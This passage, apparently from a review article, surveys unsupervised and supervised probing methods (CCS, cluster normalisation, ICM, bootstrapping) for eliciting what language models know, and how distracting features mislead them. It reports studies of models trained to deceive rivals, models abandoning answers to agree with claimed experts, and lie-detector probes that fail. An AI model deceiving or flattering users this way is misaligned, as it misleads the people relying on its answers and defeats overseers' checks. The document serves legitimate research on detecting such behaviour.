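The second experiment replaced the random words with an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave her opinion on whether the review was positive or negative. The researchers chose her opinion at random, so it was right half the time. All three methods predicted Alice's opinion well and the review's sentiment badly. For T5-FLAN-XXL, the prompt had to repeat her opinion several times to produce a similar effect.

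Farquhar and colleagues point out that these probes may not have detected an opinion. The prompt contains "positive" or "negative" twice, once as Alice's view and once as the answer at the end. A probe that detects whether the two words match would reproduce Alice's opinion every time without representing Alice or anyone's beliefs. One could test this by wording her view differently, for instance by saying that she loved the film.

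In the third experiment, the prompt gave a few examples of Alice sorting short texts by topic and explained that she always gave the wrong answer for companies because she disliked capitalism. It did not state an opinion about the text in question. Nearly half of the 50 CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for new texts about companies. Those probes did well on other topics, so they were not simply bad probes. K-means and the principal-component method stayed accurate. T5-FLAN-XXL stayed accurate with all the methods, and the results for T5-11B were poor even with the ordinary prompt.

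Word matching can't easily explain this result, but some of the probes may have correctly judged whether the final sentence was true while failing at the researchers' intended task. Each text ended with a report that Alice "says" one of the two choices. Given what the prompt had explained about her, the report that she chose wrongly was more likely, and arguably true.

In the fourth experiment, Farquhar and colleagues inserted no distracting feature and varied only the prompt. They asked Chinchilla about common misconceptions using three prompts: a plain one, one with instructions to interpret questions literally and research them carefully, and one that presented these as instructions to a Professor Smith. Accuracy was lowest with the plain prompt, especially for k-means and the principal-component method. A designer without labels can't tell which prompt works best, and the theory behind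 CCS gives no reason to prefer one.

In the fifth experiment, CCS and the principal-component method gave the same answer more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would, even though only CCS has a consistency loss.

### Why the most prominent difference wins

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, explain why CCS behaves so much like simpler methods. They trained probes on Llama-2-7B with each half of the CCS loss separately, using five datasets on which CCS works well. Accuracy was 87 to 100 per cent with the full loss, 81 to 100 per cent with the confidence loss alone, and only 60 to 70 per cent with the consistency loss alone.

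The consistency loss, which expresses the special structure of truth, does little by itself. A probe can satisfy it by using a direction in which the activations hardly vary, because every probability is then close to 0.5 and the two probabilities for any pair add up to about 1. The confidence loss pushes the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot, and these include the direction of truth only if truth is prominent enough. K-means also tends to split data along high-variance directions, which is why it split the invented pitches by sex.

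It is less obvious why "Banana" should matter. Both texts in a pair end with it, so comparing them ought to cancel it out. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, suggest that the model also represents combinations of features. Suppose one activation is +1 for "positive" with "Banana" and for "negative" with "Shed", and −1 for the other two combinations:

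| End of the text | Activation | After ordinary normalization | After normalization within each word |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive, Banana | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| negative, Banana | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| positive, Shed | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| negative, Shed | +1 | +1 | 0 |

The activation averages 0 over the "positive" texts and also over the "negative" ones, so ordinary normalization doesn't change it. Within each pair it has opposite signs, as an activation for truth would. A probe that uses it can be consistent and confident, but it separates "Banana" from "Shed".

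### Normalizing each cluster separately

The last column of the table shows Laurito and colleagues' remedy, which subtracts each group's average from the values in that group. Every "positive" text in the "Banana" prompts has the value +1, so the subtraction leaves 0, as it does in the other three groups. An activation for truth remains, because the "positive" text in the "Banana" prompts is true for some reviews and false for others.

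The program has to find these groups without labels, so it first averages the activations of the two texts in each pair. This should cancel both the last word of the answer and its truth but keep "Banana" or "Shed". It then clusters these averages with HDBSCAN, which doesn't need the number of clusters in advance. Finally, it normalises the "positive" and "negative" texts separately within each cluster and trains the probe as before.

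The table gives average accuracy on the sentiment of film reviews for another language model, Mistral-7B.

| Distraction | Method | Ordinary normalization | By cluster | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random words | Principal component | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's stated opinion | Principal component | 68% | 69% | 85% |

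The remedy recovers much of the lost accuracy in three of the four cases, and Laurito and colleagues found similar improvements for random words in five other models. But if the clusters separated the positive reviews from the negative ones, the same subtraction would remove the information about truth, because among positive reviews the text that ends in "positive" is always the true one. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes the averages carry no information about truth. They think this assumption holds in practice but say it may need further investigation.

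The method also doesn't correct for the choice of prompt. On a collection of common misconceptions, CCS with ordinary normalization scored 66 per cent with a plain prompt and 76 per cent with the Professor Smith prompt, and normalizing by cluster changed either score by at most one point. A probe trained with labels scored 81 per cent with both prompts, so it could find the information equally well with either one. Laurito and colleagues conclude that their method removes distractions but can't separate what a model knows from what a character it simulates would know.

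### Are planted features too artificial?

One objection to the experiments is that real prompts don't end in "Banana". Farquhar and colleagues concede this, and moved on to opinions for that reason. Laurito and colleagues' attempt to repeat the work partly supports the objection. With Mistral-7B, Alice's stated opinion reduced most CCS probes to chance on sentiment, but only a few probes predicted her opinion instead. In other models her opinion often interfered with the probes, but less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. When her opinion was only implied, CCS stayed accurate in all three models tested, so that result did not replicate. The two teams used different language models, which may explain why their results differ.

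Schouten and Bloem found a case in which nobody had planted anything. COPA is a collection of questions about everyday causes and effects, each with two possible answers. After "The host served dinner to his guests", for example, the choices are that the guests were gracious or that they went hungry. CCS averaged 59 per cent accuracy on COPA over 30 seeds, and its best run reached 68 per cent.

Schouten and Bloem's own method returns a ranked list of directions instead of a single probe. Each direction's eigenvalue measures how strongly it contrasts the two texts in a pair compared with the variation among texts in general. For COPA, the top direction seemed to separate pleasant events from unpleasant ones, and the second predicted the right answer 70 per cent of the time, so sentiment was apparently more prominent than truth. They identified sentiment by reading the examples with the most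 extreme values, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with sentiment labels would be.

The eigenvalues can warn, without labels, that CCS may be unreliable. The first eigenvalue was much larger than the rest where CCS worked reliably, and closer to them where it didn't. But a single large eigenvalue shows only that one contrast dominates, and that contrast could presumably be "Banana" against "Shed" rather than true against false.

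### Could someone check the candidates one by one?

Burns had anticipated part of the criticism in a December 2022 post. As Farquhar and colleagues report it, a model may contain some other features that behave like truth, but they will be few, so researchers could list them all and work out which one represents the model's own knowledge.

Farquhar and colleagues doubt that only a few features are consistent under negation, as truth is. A model can better predict text from the internet if it represents what different political groups, cultures, believers in various superstitions and famous people think, and each of these sets of beliefs is roughly consistent in this way. Adding more rules of logic to the loss would exclude "Banana" but not someone else's coherent set of beliefs. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) gives some evidence that models represent such beliefs,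 using linear probes trained on Mistral-7B-Instruct to estimate how likely a belief is from a particular person's point of view.

The experiments with Alice don't show how many of these features are prominent enough for an unsupervised method to find. Even if only a few are, researchers would have trouble ruling out some of the wrong ones. They can rule out a flat-earther's beliefs with a few questions about the earth, but not a feature that represents what well-informed people believe, because it agrees with the truth on every question that people can check. It differs from the truth only on questions that people get wrong or can't answer, and those questions motivated the search for a method without labels.

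### Truth probes with labels

Researchers continue to use and extend CCS, for example in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025), but much of the work in 2026 is on probes trained with labels. Labels rule out a property like "Banana", which matches the correct answer only half the time, but not one that matches it in every training example.

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) demonstrates this with a game. The prompt gives a language model a secret, either 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the secret and the answer the game calls for are always the same. A probe trained on those conversations to recover the secret could therefore be tracking either one.

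Jayabahu measured the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a score of 0 means the ranking is fully reversed. In a Gemma-2-9B model trained to deceive every rival, probes trained only on conversations with allies scored 0.006 on conversations with rivals. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, so the secret was still detectable when the model deceived rivals. However, the second set of probes also had about twice as many examples, and they may have detected a copy of the secret from the prompt.

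Sentence structure can cause the same confusion. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, the probes almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones. In the middle layers they worked for both kinds of statement, so a researcher who looked at only one layer could have concluded either that the probes handle negation or that they fail on it.

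*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports a test similar to the experiment with Alice. A user who claims expertise states an answer, and the language model abandons its own answer to agree. Probes trained on one kind of statement (ordinary facts, logic, definitions, fiction or ethics) worked well on the other kinds, but their AUROC for detecting this false agreement was only about 0.55. A probe trained on all the kinds together, including false agreement, did well on all of them, so a general direction exists, but ordinary true and false statements were not enough to find it.

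The evidence on simulated characters is mixed. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures and applied probes trained on modern facts to claims those figures would have believed. On a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones 1, training the model to answer in character raised the scores of these claims by only 0.05. The scores still mostly matched modern facts, but falsehoods the character would have believed consistently scored higher than ones the character would have rejected. Sturgeon and colleagues caution that the probes may measure how coherent or likely a statement is rather than belief.

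von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, separated truth from one such rival by asking for a sum with the answer in square brackets. The correct answer came in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. On the same language model, all but one of the earlier probes they tested had an AUROC below 0.4, so they tended to rate the wrong answer that followed the instruction as truer. The exception failed completely on another test, in which a character privately held a false belief.

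Von Klinski and colleagues trained their own probe on simple facts, including examples in which the prompt required the wrong answer. It scored 1.000 on both tests, which is unsurprising given its training. It also scored 0.976 at ranking correct answers above a character's answers when the language model was prompted to be, for example, a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The best earlier probe scored 0.901. They define "true" here as what the model says as an ordinary assistant, a definition they chose for safety reasons. They also expect to find more rivals to truth. On the newer Gemma 4 31B, one earlier probe passed all three of their tests for such rivals almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 on the characters.

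## Labels that a language model produces without human examples

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) uses a language model's activations to look for truth. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used the model's answers instead. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), uses the model's predictions to label a collection of claims as true or false, then trains the model on those labels. The prompt states the intended category, for example by asking whether a solution to a maths problem is correct. But nobody supplies correct answers, so the labels can still follow some other feature of the claims.

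### How the search works

ICM starts with a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training as an assistant. Each example x is a claim such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B", and its label y is True or False. For a set D of labelled examples, the score is

U(D) = α P(D) − I(D)

P(D) = Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples)

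P(D) measures mutual predictability. For each example, the program puts all the other labelled examples in the prompt and records the probability the model gives to the label yᵢ. The sum over all examples is high when the labels follow a pattern that the model can continue. I(D) counts contradictions, such as labelling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true. The weight α starts at 50.

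Two thousand claims have 2²⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings, so the program searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. It picks another example, usually one related to a claim that already has a label, and gives it the label the model considers most probable.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, it compares the consistent ways of labelling the two claims and keeps the one with the highest score.
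4. It keeps the change if U rises. If U falls by d, it keeps the change with probability exp(−d/T), where T starts at 10 and gradually shrinks, so bad changes become rarer.

The program repeats steps 2 to 4, and can return to an example and correct it. On average it needs two to four rounds per example.

An invented example shows what the score rewards. Each of 50 pairs contains a left-wing and a right-wing political statement, and either is equally likely to be the more accurate. Each pair yields two claims, one that the first statement is more accurate and one that the second is, for a total of 100 claims.

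| What the labels follow | Probability of each label, given the rest | α P(D) | I(D) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | −1,116 | 0 | −1,116 |
| Political leaning | 0.95 | −256 | 0 | −256 |
| Nothing (every claim is "True") | 0.99 | −50 | 100 | −150 |

Labels that always favour the left-wing statement never contradict one another, so I(D) can't exclude them. They score higher than the accurate labels only because the model can predict them more easily. Labelling every claim "True" scores highest, because the penalty for contradictions is too small. Wen and colleagues likewise found that maximising the score left many contradictions, so the program also repairs them directly in step 3.

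### Results on four tasks

Wen and colleagues used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model for the maths task and the 70-billion-parameter model for the others. The table gives accuracy on new examples.

| Task | CCS | Labels from GPT-4o | Labels from people or the benchmark | ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? (GSM8K) | 67.0% | 75.1% | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 63.0% | 81.9% | 92.0% | 90.9% |
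| Which response is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 53.0% | 65.2% | 65.5% | 68.0% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | – | 77.0% | 80.5% | 79.7% |

For Alpaca, each comparison label came from one person, and ICM did slightly better. In the other three tasks, it nearly matched training or prompting with correct labels.

The author's gender is the intended category in the blog task, whereas the speaker's sex was a nuisance factor in the tone experiments. Each example pairs a post by a man with a post by a woman. Five people who attempted the task were right only 60 per cent of the time, so human labels would have limited the model's accuracy. ICM uses the same scoring formula for all four tasks, and only the question in the prompt specifies gender as the category. Pairing the posts by gender also helped.

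Wen and colleagues then trained a chat assistant from the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet. They labelled 5,000 pairs of responses with a variant of ICM, used the labels to train a reward model, which scores responses, and trained the assistant to get high scores. A separate reward model rated this assistant about as highly on average as one trained with human labels. This assistant did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. The team's earlier announcement, *Unsupervised Elicitation*, had reported that an assistant based on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku did better than its human-supervised counterpart.

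### A preference for poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues also designed a task on which ICM should fail. They imagined someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems, only one of which mentioned it. The prompt asked only which poem was better. ICM's labels were no more accurate than guesses. They say ICM failed because the preference isn't salient to the model, whose concept of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun.

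Another problem with the task is that neither the poems nor the question reveals the preference, so no method could find it without examples. Asking which poem mentions the sun would presumably have worked. In a 2025 forum post, also titled *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, the developers acknowledge that ICM still needs a human-written task description or set of principles, because ICM gives limited control over the resulting model's behaviour. The sun poems don't test whether a clear description is enough.

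### Which parts of the method matter

In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues reported in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that much simpler methods come close to ICM on the same tasks. One puts a few randomly labelled examples in the prompt, which show the model what the task looks like even though the labels carry no information. This alone recovered 53 to 93 per cent of the gap between prompting with no examples and prompting with many correctly labelled ones. Another method, bootstrapping, uses the model's answers from one round as the examples for the next. It recovered 83 to 100 per cent of the gap when contradictions were removed after each round.

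Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce the original ICM results, even with the published code and settings that ICM's developers had confirmed. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75 per cent and then fell to about 46. On the blog task, it reached about 65 per cent and then fell to about 60. Stopping each search at its best point would have given higher accuracy, but finding that point requires correct labels.

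They also found reasons to discount two of the published successes. On TruthfulQA, the rule against contradictions relied on the correct labels, because it forced answers to the same question to receive the same label whenever their correct labels matched. One question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government, and the wrong answers include London, Rome and Moscow. If the model recognises one of these as wrong, the rule labels the others wrong too. On the blog task, their model scored about 75 per cent with no examples and 78 per cent with correct ones, so even correct examples barely helped. Wen and colleagues' model had scored about 65 per cent with no examples, possibly because of how they formatted the prompt.

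The simple methods also fell behind with more data. With about 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, training on correct labels gained about 10 percentage points, while the unsupervised methods gained less, and some fell to near chance. Shrivastava and colleagues did not try ICM at this size. It already took hours to label 256 examples with the larger Llama model.

There is better evidence that coherent labels are useful, however one obtains them. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, used ICM to label the survey answers typical of a country or a political affiliation. For comparison, they randomly altered the labels to make them less coherent but equally accurate. In both surveys, accuracy on new questions was about eight points lower when the prompts contained the altered labels. Wen and colleagues had seen a similar effect. A likely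 reason is that ICM's mistakes are ones the model would make anyway, so they disturb its predictions less than random mistakes do. If so, coherent labels help a model apply a concept it already has, whether or not it is the concept the designer wants.

### Coherent but wrong

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of their joint probability under the pretrained model, and shows that ICM maximises a close variant of this.

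In one example, there is a 30 per cent probability that someone uses mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The remaining 70 per cent is divided equally among four combinations, with mustard or something else on burgers and ketchup or something else on fries, so each has a probability of 17.5 per cent. Mayonnaise on both is therefore the most coherent pair of answers and the most likely to be right on both questions. But on each question taken alone, mayonnaise is right only 30 per cent of the time, while mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries are each right 35 per cent of the time.

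One objection is that a conspiracy theory can be coherent too. Qiu and colleagues reply that a pretrained model has absorbed so much information that most such theories contradict some of it, but they leave open whether this is enough to single out one answer. The reply is less convincing for political leaning because, as Farquhar and colleagues argued, it is useful for a language model to represent several coherent outlooks.

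Qiu and colleagues have some evidence that coherence tracks truth. They asked GPT-5 for honest and deliberately misleading solutions to hard maths problems, and had a very small model score them. The misleading solutions looked more probable when scored one at a time, but the honest ones scored higher on how well solutions to related problems predicted one another. They caution that the pattern may not hold when a model deceives without being asked to.

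### Measuring salience with added features

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested cases where the prompt names the intended category but the data contain a distraction. Farquhar and colleagues had planted distractions to test CCS and two related methods in 2023. The new tests cover more methods and more realistic data, including fact-checked political statements, comments on news sites and computer commands.

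Canavan and colleagues ran the tests on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The unsupervised methods they tested were CCS, the principal-component method and bootstrapping. They also tested easy-to-hard generalization, which trains a probe on easy labelled examples and applies it to a harder task. For comparison, they included simple baselines, and versions with correct labels to show what was achievable. They used bootstrapping in place of ICM because it needs much less computation and produces labels of similar accuracy, so the results apply to ICM only indirectly.

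In the first test, the 8-billion-parameter model had to identify which of two solutions to a maths problem was correct. The researchers picked one of the solutions at random and added a feature to it.

| Added feature | Typical change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| The prompt says that a professor gave the same answer | Falls by more than 10 points |
| Extra or altered punctuation | Within 5 points of the original |
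| Past or future tense instead of present | Within 2 points of the original |

A 10-point fall in accuracy can mean that the professor decides many of the answers. For example, a method that is normally right 80 per cent of the time would fall to 70 per cent if it followed the professor on a third of the problems and got only half of those right.

Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's answer is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense. The size of the fall is a practical measure of salience, so it can't also be independent evidence that salience caused the fall. Unlike punctuation, a professor's opinion is also normally good evidence about the right answer. These professors were right only half the time, which a method without labels could not detect.

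Normalising each cluster separately, as Laurito and colleagues proposed, had reduced the effect of planted words and opinions in other models, but it made no appreciable difference to the professor's influence here.

### Political leaning instead of factual correctness

The LIAR collection contains political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Canavan and colleagues used a version in which factual correctness and political leaning were uncorrelated. Every method's predictions followed leaning more closely than correctness when the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, as they should. The predictions still did so when the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, except for those of one type of combined predictor.

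The sun poems failed because the prompt never mentioned the preference, but here the prompt named the intended category and most methods still found the other one. This may be partly because a small model may not know whether a politician's claim is true, while the speaker's side is often clear from the wording. Whatever the cause, a designer without labels would have the same problem.

The result was similar for online comments. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapping produced predictions that followed toxicity about as closely as they followed sexual explicitness, or more closely.

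### When nearly all the examples belong to one class

All of these tests used balanced data, but someone looking for malicious code will mostly have harmless code to train on. Classes of unequal size had already caused problems for InfoGAN's digit codes. CCS has a different weakness, because it normalises the "True" and "False" texts separately.

Suppose an activation is 1 for a true text and 0 for a false one, and a share q of the claims is correct. The "True" texts then average q and the "False" texts average 1 − q. After normalization, the difference between the two texts in a pair is 2(1 − q) for a correct claim and −2q for an incorrect one. The variance of this difference is

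4q(1 − q)

The formula gives 1 when half the claims are correct, but only 0.04 when 99 per cent are. If all the claims are correct, it gives 0 and nothing about truth remains in the normalised training data, so methods that look for directions of high variance should fail. The formula also gives 0 if all the claims are incorrect.

The maths data only partly support this. CCS and the principal-component method did much worse than with balanced data when every solution in the training set was correct, but at least as well when every solution was incorrect. Canavan and colleagues call this surprising and don't explain it. Real activations must differ from the simple case above in some way that affects the result.

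The results for computer commands were worse. The task was to rank safe sequences of commands above malicious ones, measured by AUROC. When 99 or 100 per cent of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them exceeded 0.75. A probe that avoided this imbalance by learning from easy labelled examples scored 0.87 with the larger model but only 0.67 with the smaller one. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary by the same team, attributes the poor scores on balanced data partly to distracting features such as length.

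### Questions with no factual answer

Some questions have no correct answer, or none that the model could know. A good method should then give an intermediate score. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political opinions, such as opinions about how the law should treat the right to bear arms, and used the 70-billion-parameter model. If G is the set of scores for the maths solutions and X an equal mixture of both kinds of score, they defined relative confidence as

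½ Var(G) / Var(X)

Relative confidence is 100 per cent if the maths scores vary and every opinion receives the average maths score. It is 50 per cent if the two sets of scores have the same distribution. Some methods ranked the maths solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8. But every method without labels for this task gave political opinions scores about as confident as those it gave maths solutions, with relative confidence below 60 per cent.

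Bootstrapping marked all the politically liberal answers as correct. CCS failed differently, by separating the maths from the politics. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that mixing maths and politics is unrealistic and that the obvious difference between the two kinds of text misled some methods.

### Combining predictors and adding easy examples

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. The first combines 128 or 256 predictors, either random probes or principal components, in the hope that at least some of them track the truth. The program adds them one at a time and reverses any that disagree with the current combination on more than half of the examples. If most of the predictors respond to political leaning, however, the combination will track political leaning rather than truth.

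The second remedy brings in labelled examples from an easy task, in this case comparisons of numbers. One version trains a single probe on the CCS loss and the labelled examples together. Another uses the easy task to weight the many predictors:

wᵢ = exp((AUROCᵢ − 0.5)/0.1) / Σⱼ exp((AUROCⱼ − 0.5)/0.1)

A predictor that ranks the number comparisons perfectly gets e⁵, or about 148, times the weight of one that does no better than chance. A predictor of political leaning should do badly on the comparisons and so get little weight. But a predictor of what most people believe would do as well as a predictor of truth, because most people can compare numbers.

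The remedies helped in some cases, but no method did well on all the tests. On LIAR, only combinations of principal components avoided following political leaning, and they didn't solve the same problem with online comments.

A few labels for the intended task may be more useful. Mahbub and colleagues found that ICM did worst at predicting survey answers from Nigeria, Indonesia and Britain. For each country, they added the correct answers to four questions on which the model was least certain, and ran the search again. Accuracy for Nigeria rose by more than 30 points to 70 per cent. When they chose the four questions at random instead, it was 42 per cent. Britain and Indonesia improved less. They used a single random seed, so the exact gains are uncertain.

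### Failures that nobody would notice

In Mahbub and colleagues' experiment, the coherence score fell as accuracy rose. Before they added the correct answers, the search had found a more coherent set of labels that described these countries less well, so anyone choosing by the score alone would have picked the worse labels.

Qiu and colleagues faced a related problem when they improved a small model's answers to maths problems over 40 rounds. With their best setting, accuracy rose from 25 to 36 per cent, but the best round of each run averaged 46 per cent. They recommend stopping early if accuracy or readability starts to decline, which requires a way to measure them.

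Canavan and colleagues warn that failures of this kind can go unnoticed. People most need unsupervised methods when they have no correct labels, but without those they can't check whether the method's labels follow the intended category. For example, if a company used such a method to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways people would overlook, the method could miss them for a long time without anyone knowing. Good results on standard maths problems would offer little reassurance, because those problems lack the distractions found in real data.

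Even in their stress tests, Canavan and colleagues gave the methods some help that a real user would not have. They chose which layer to probe by its accuracy on ordinary maths problems, and used correct labels to decide which side of an unsupervised probe meant "true". However, they did not test methods that retrain the whole model, which might do better. They also left out models that deliberately interfere with attempts to extract their knowledge.
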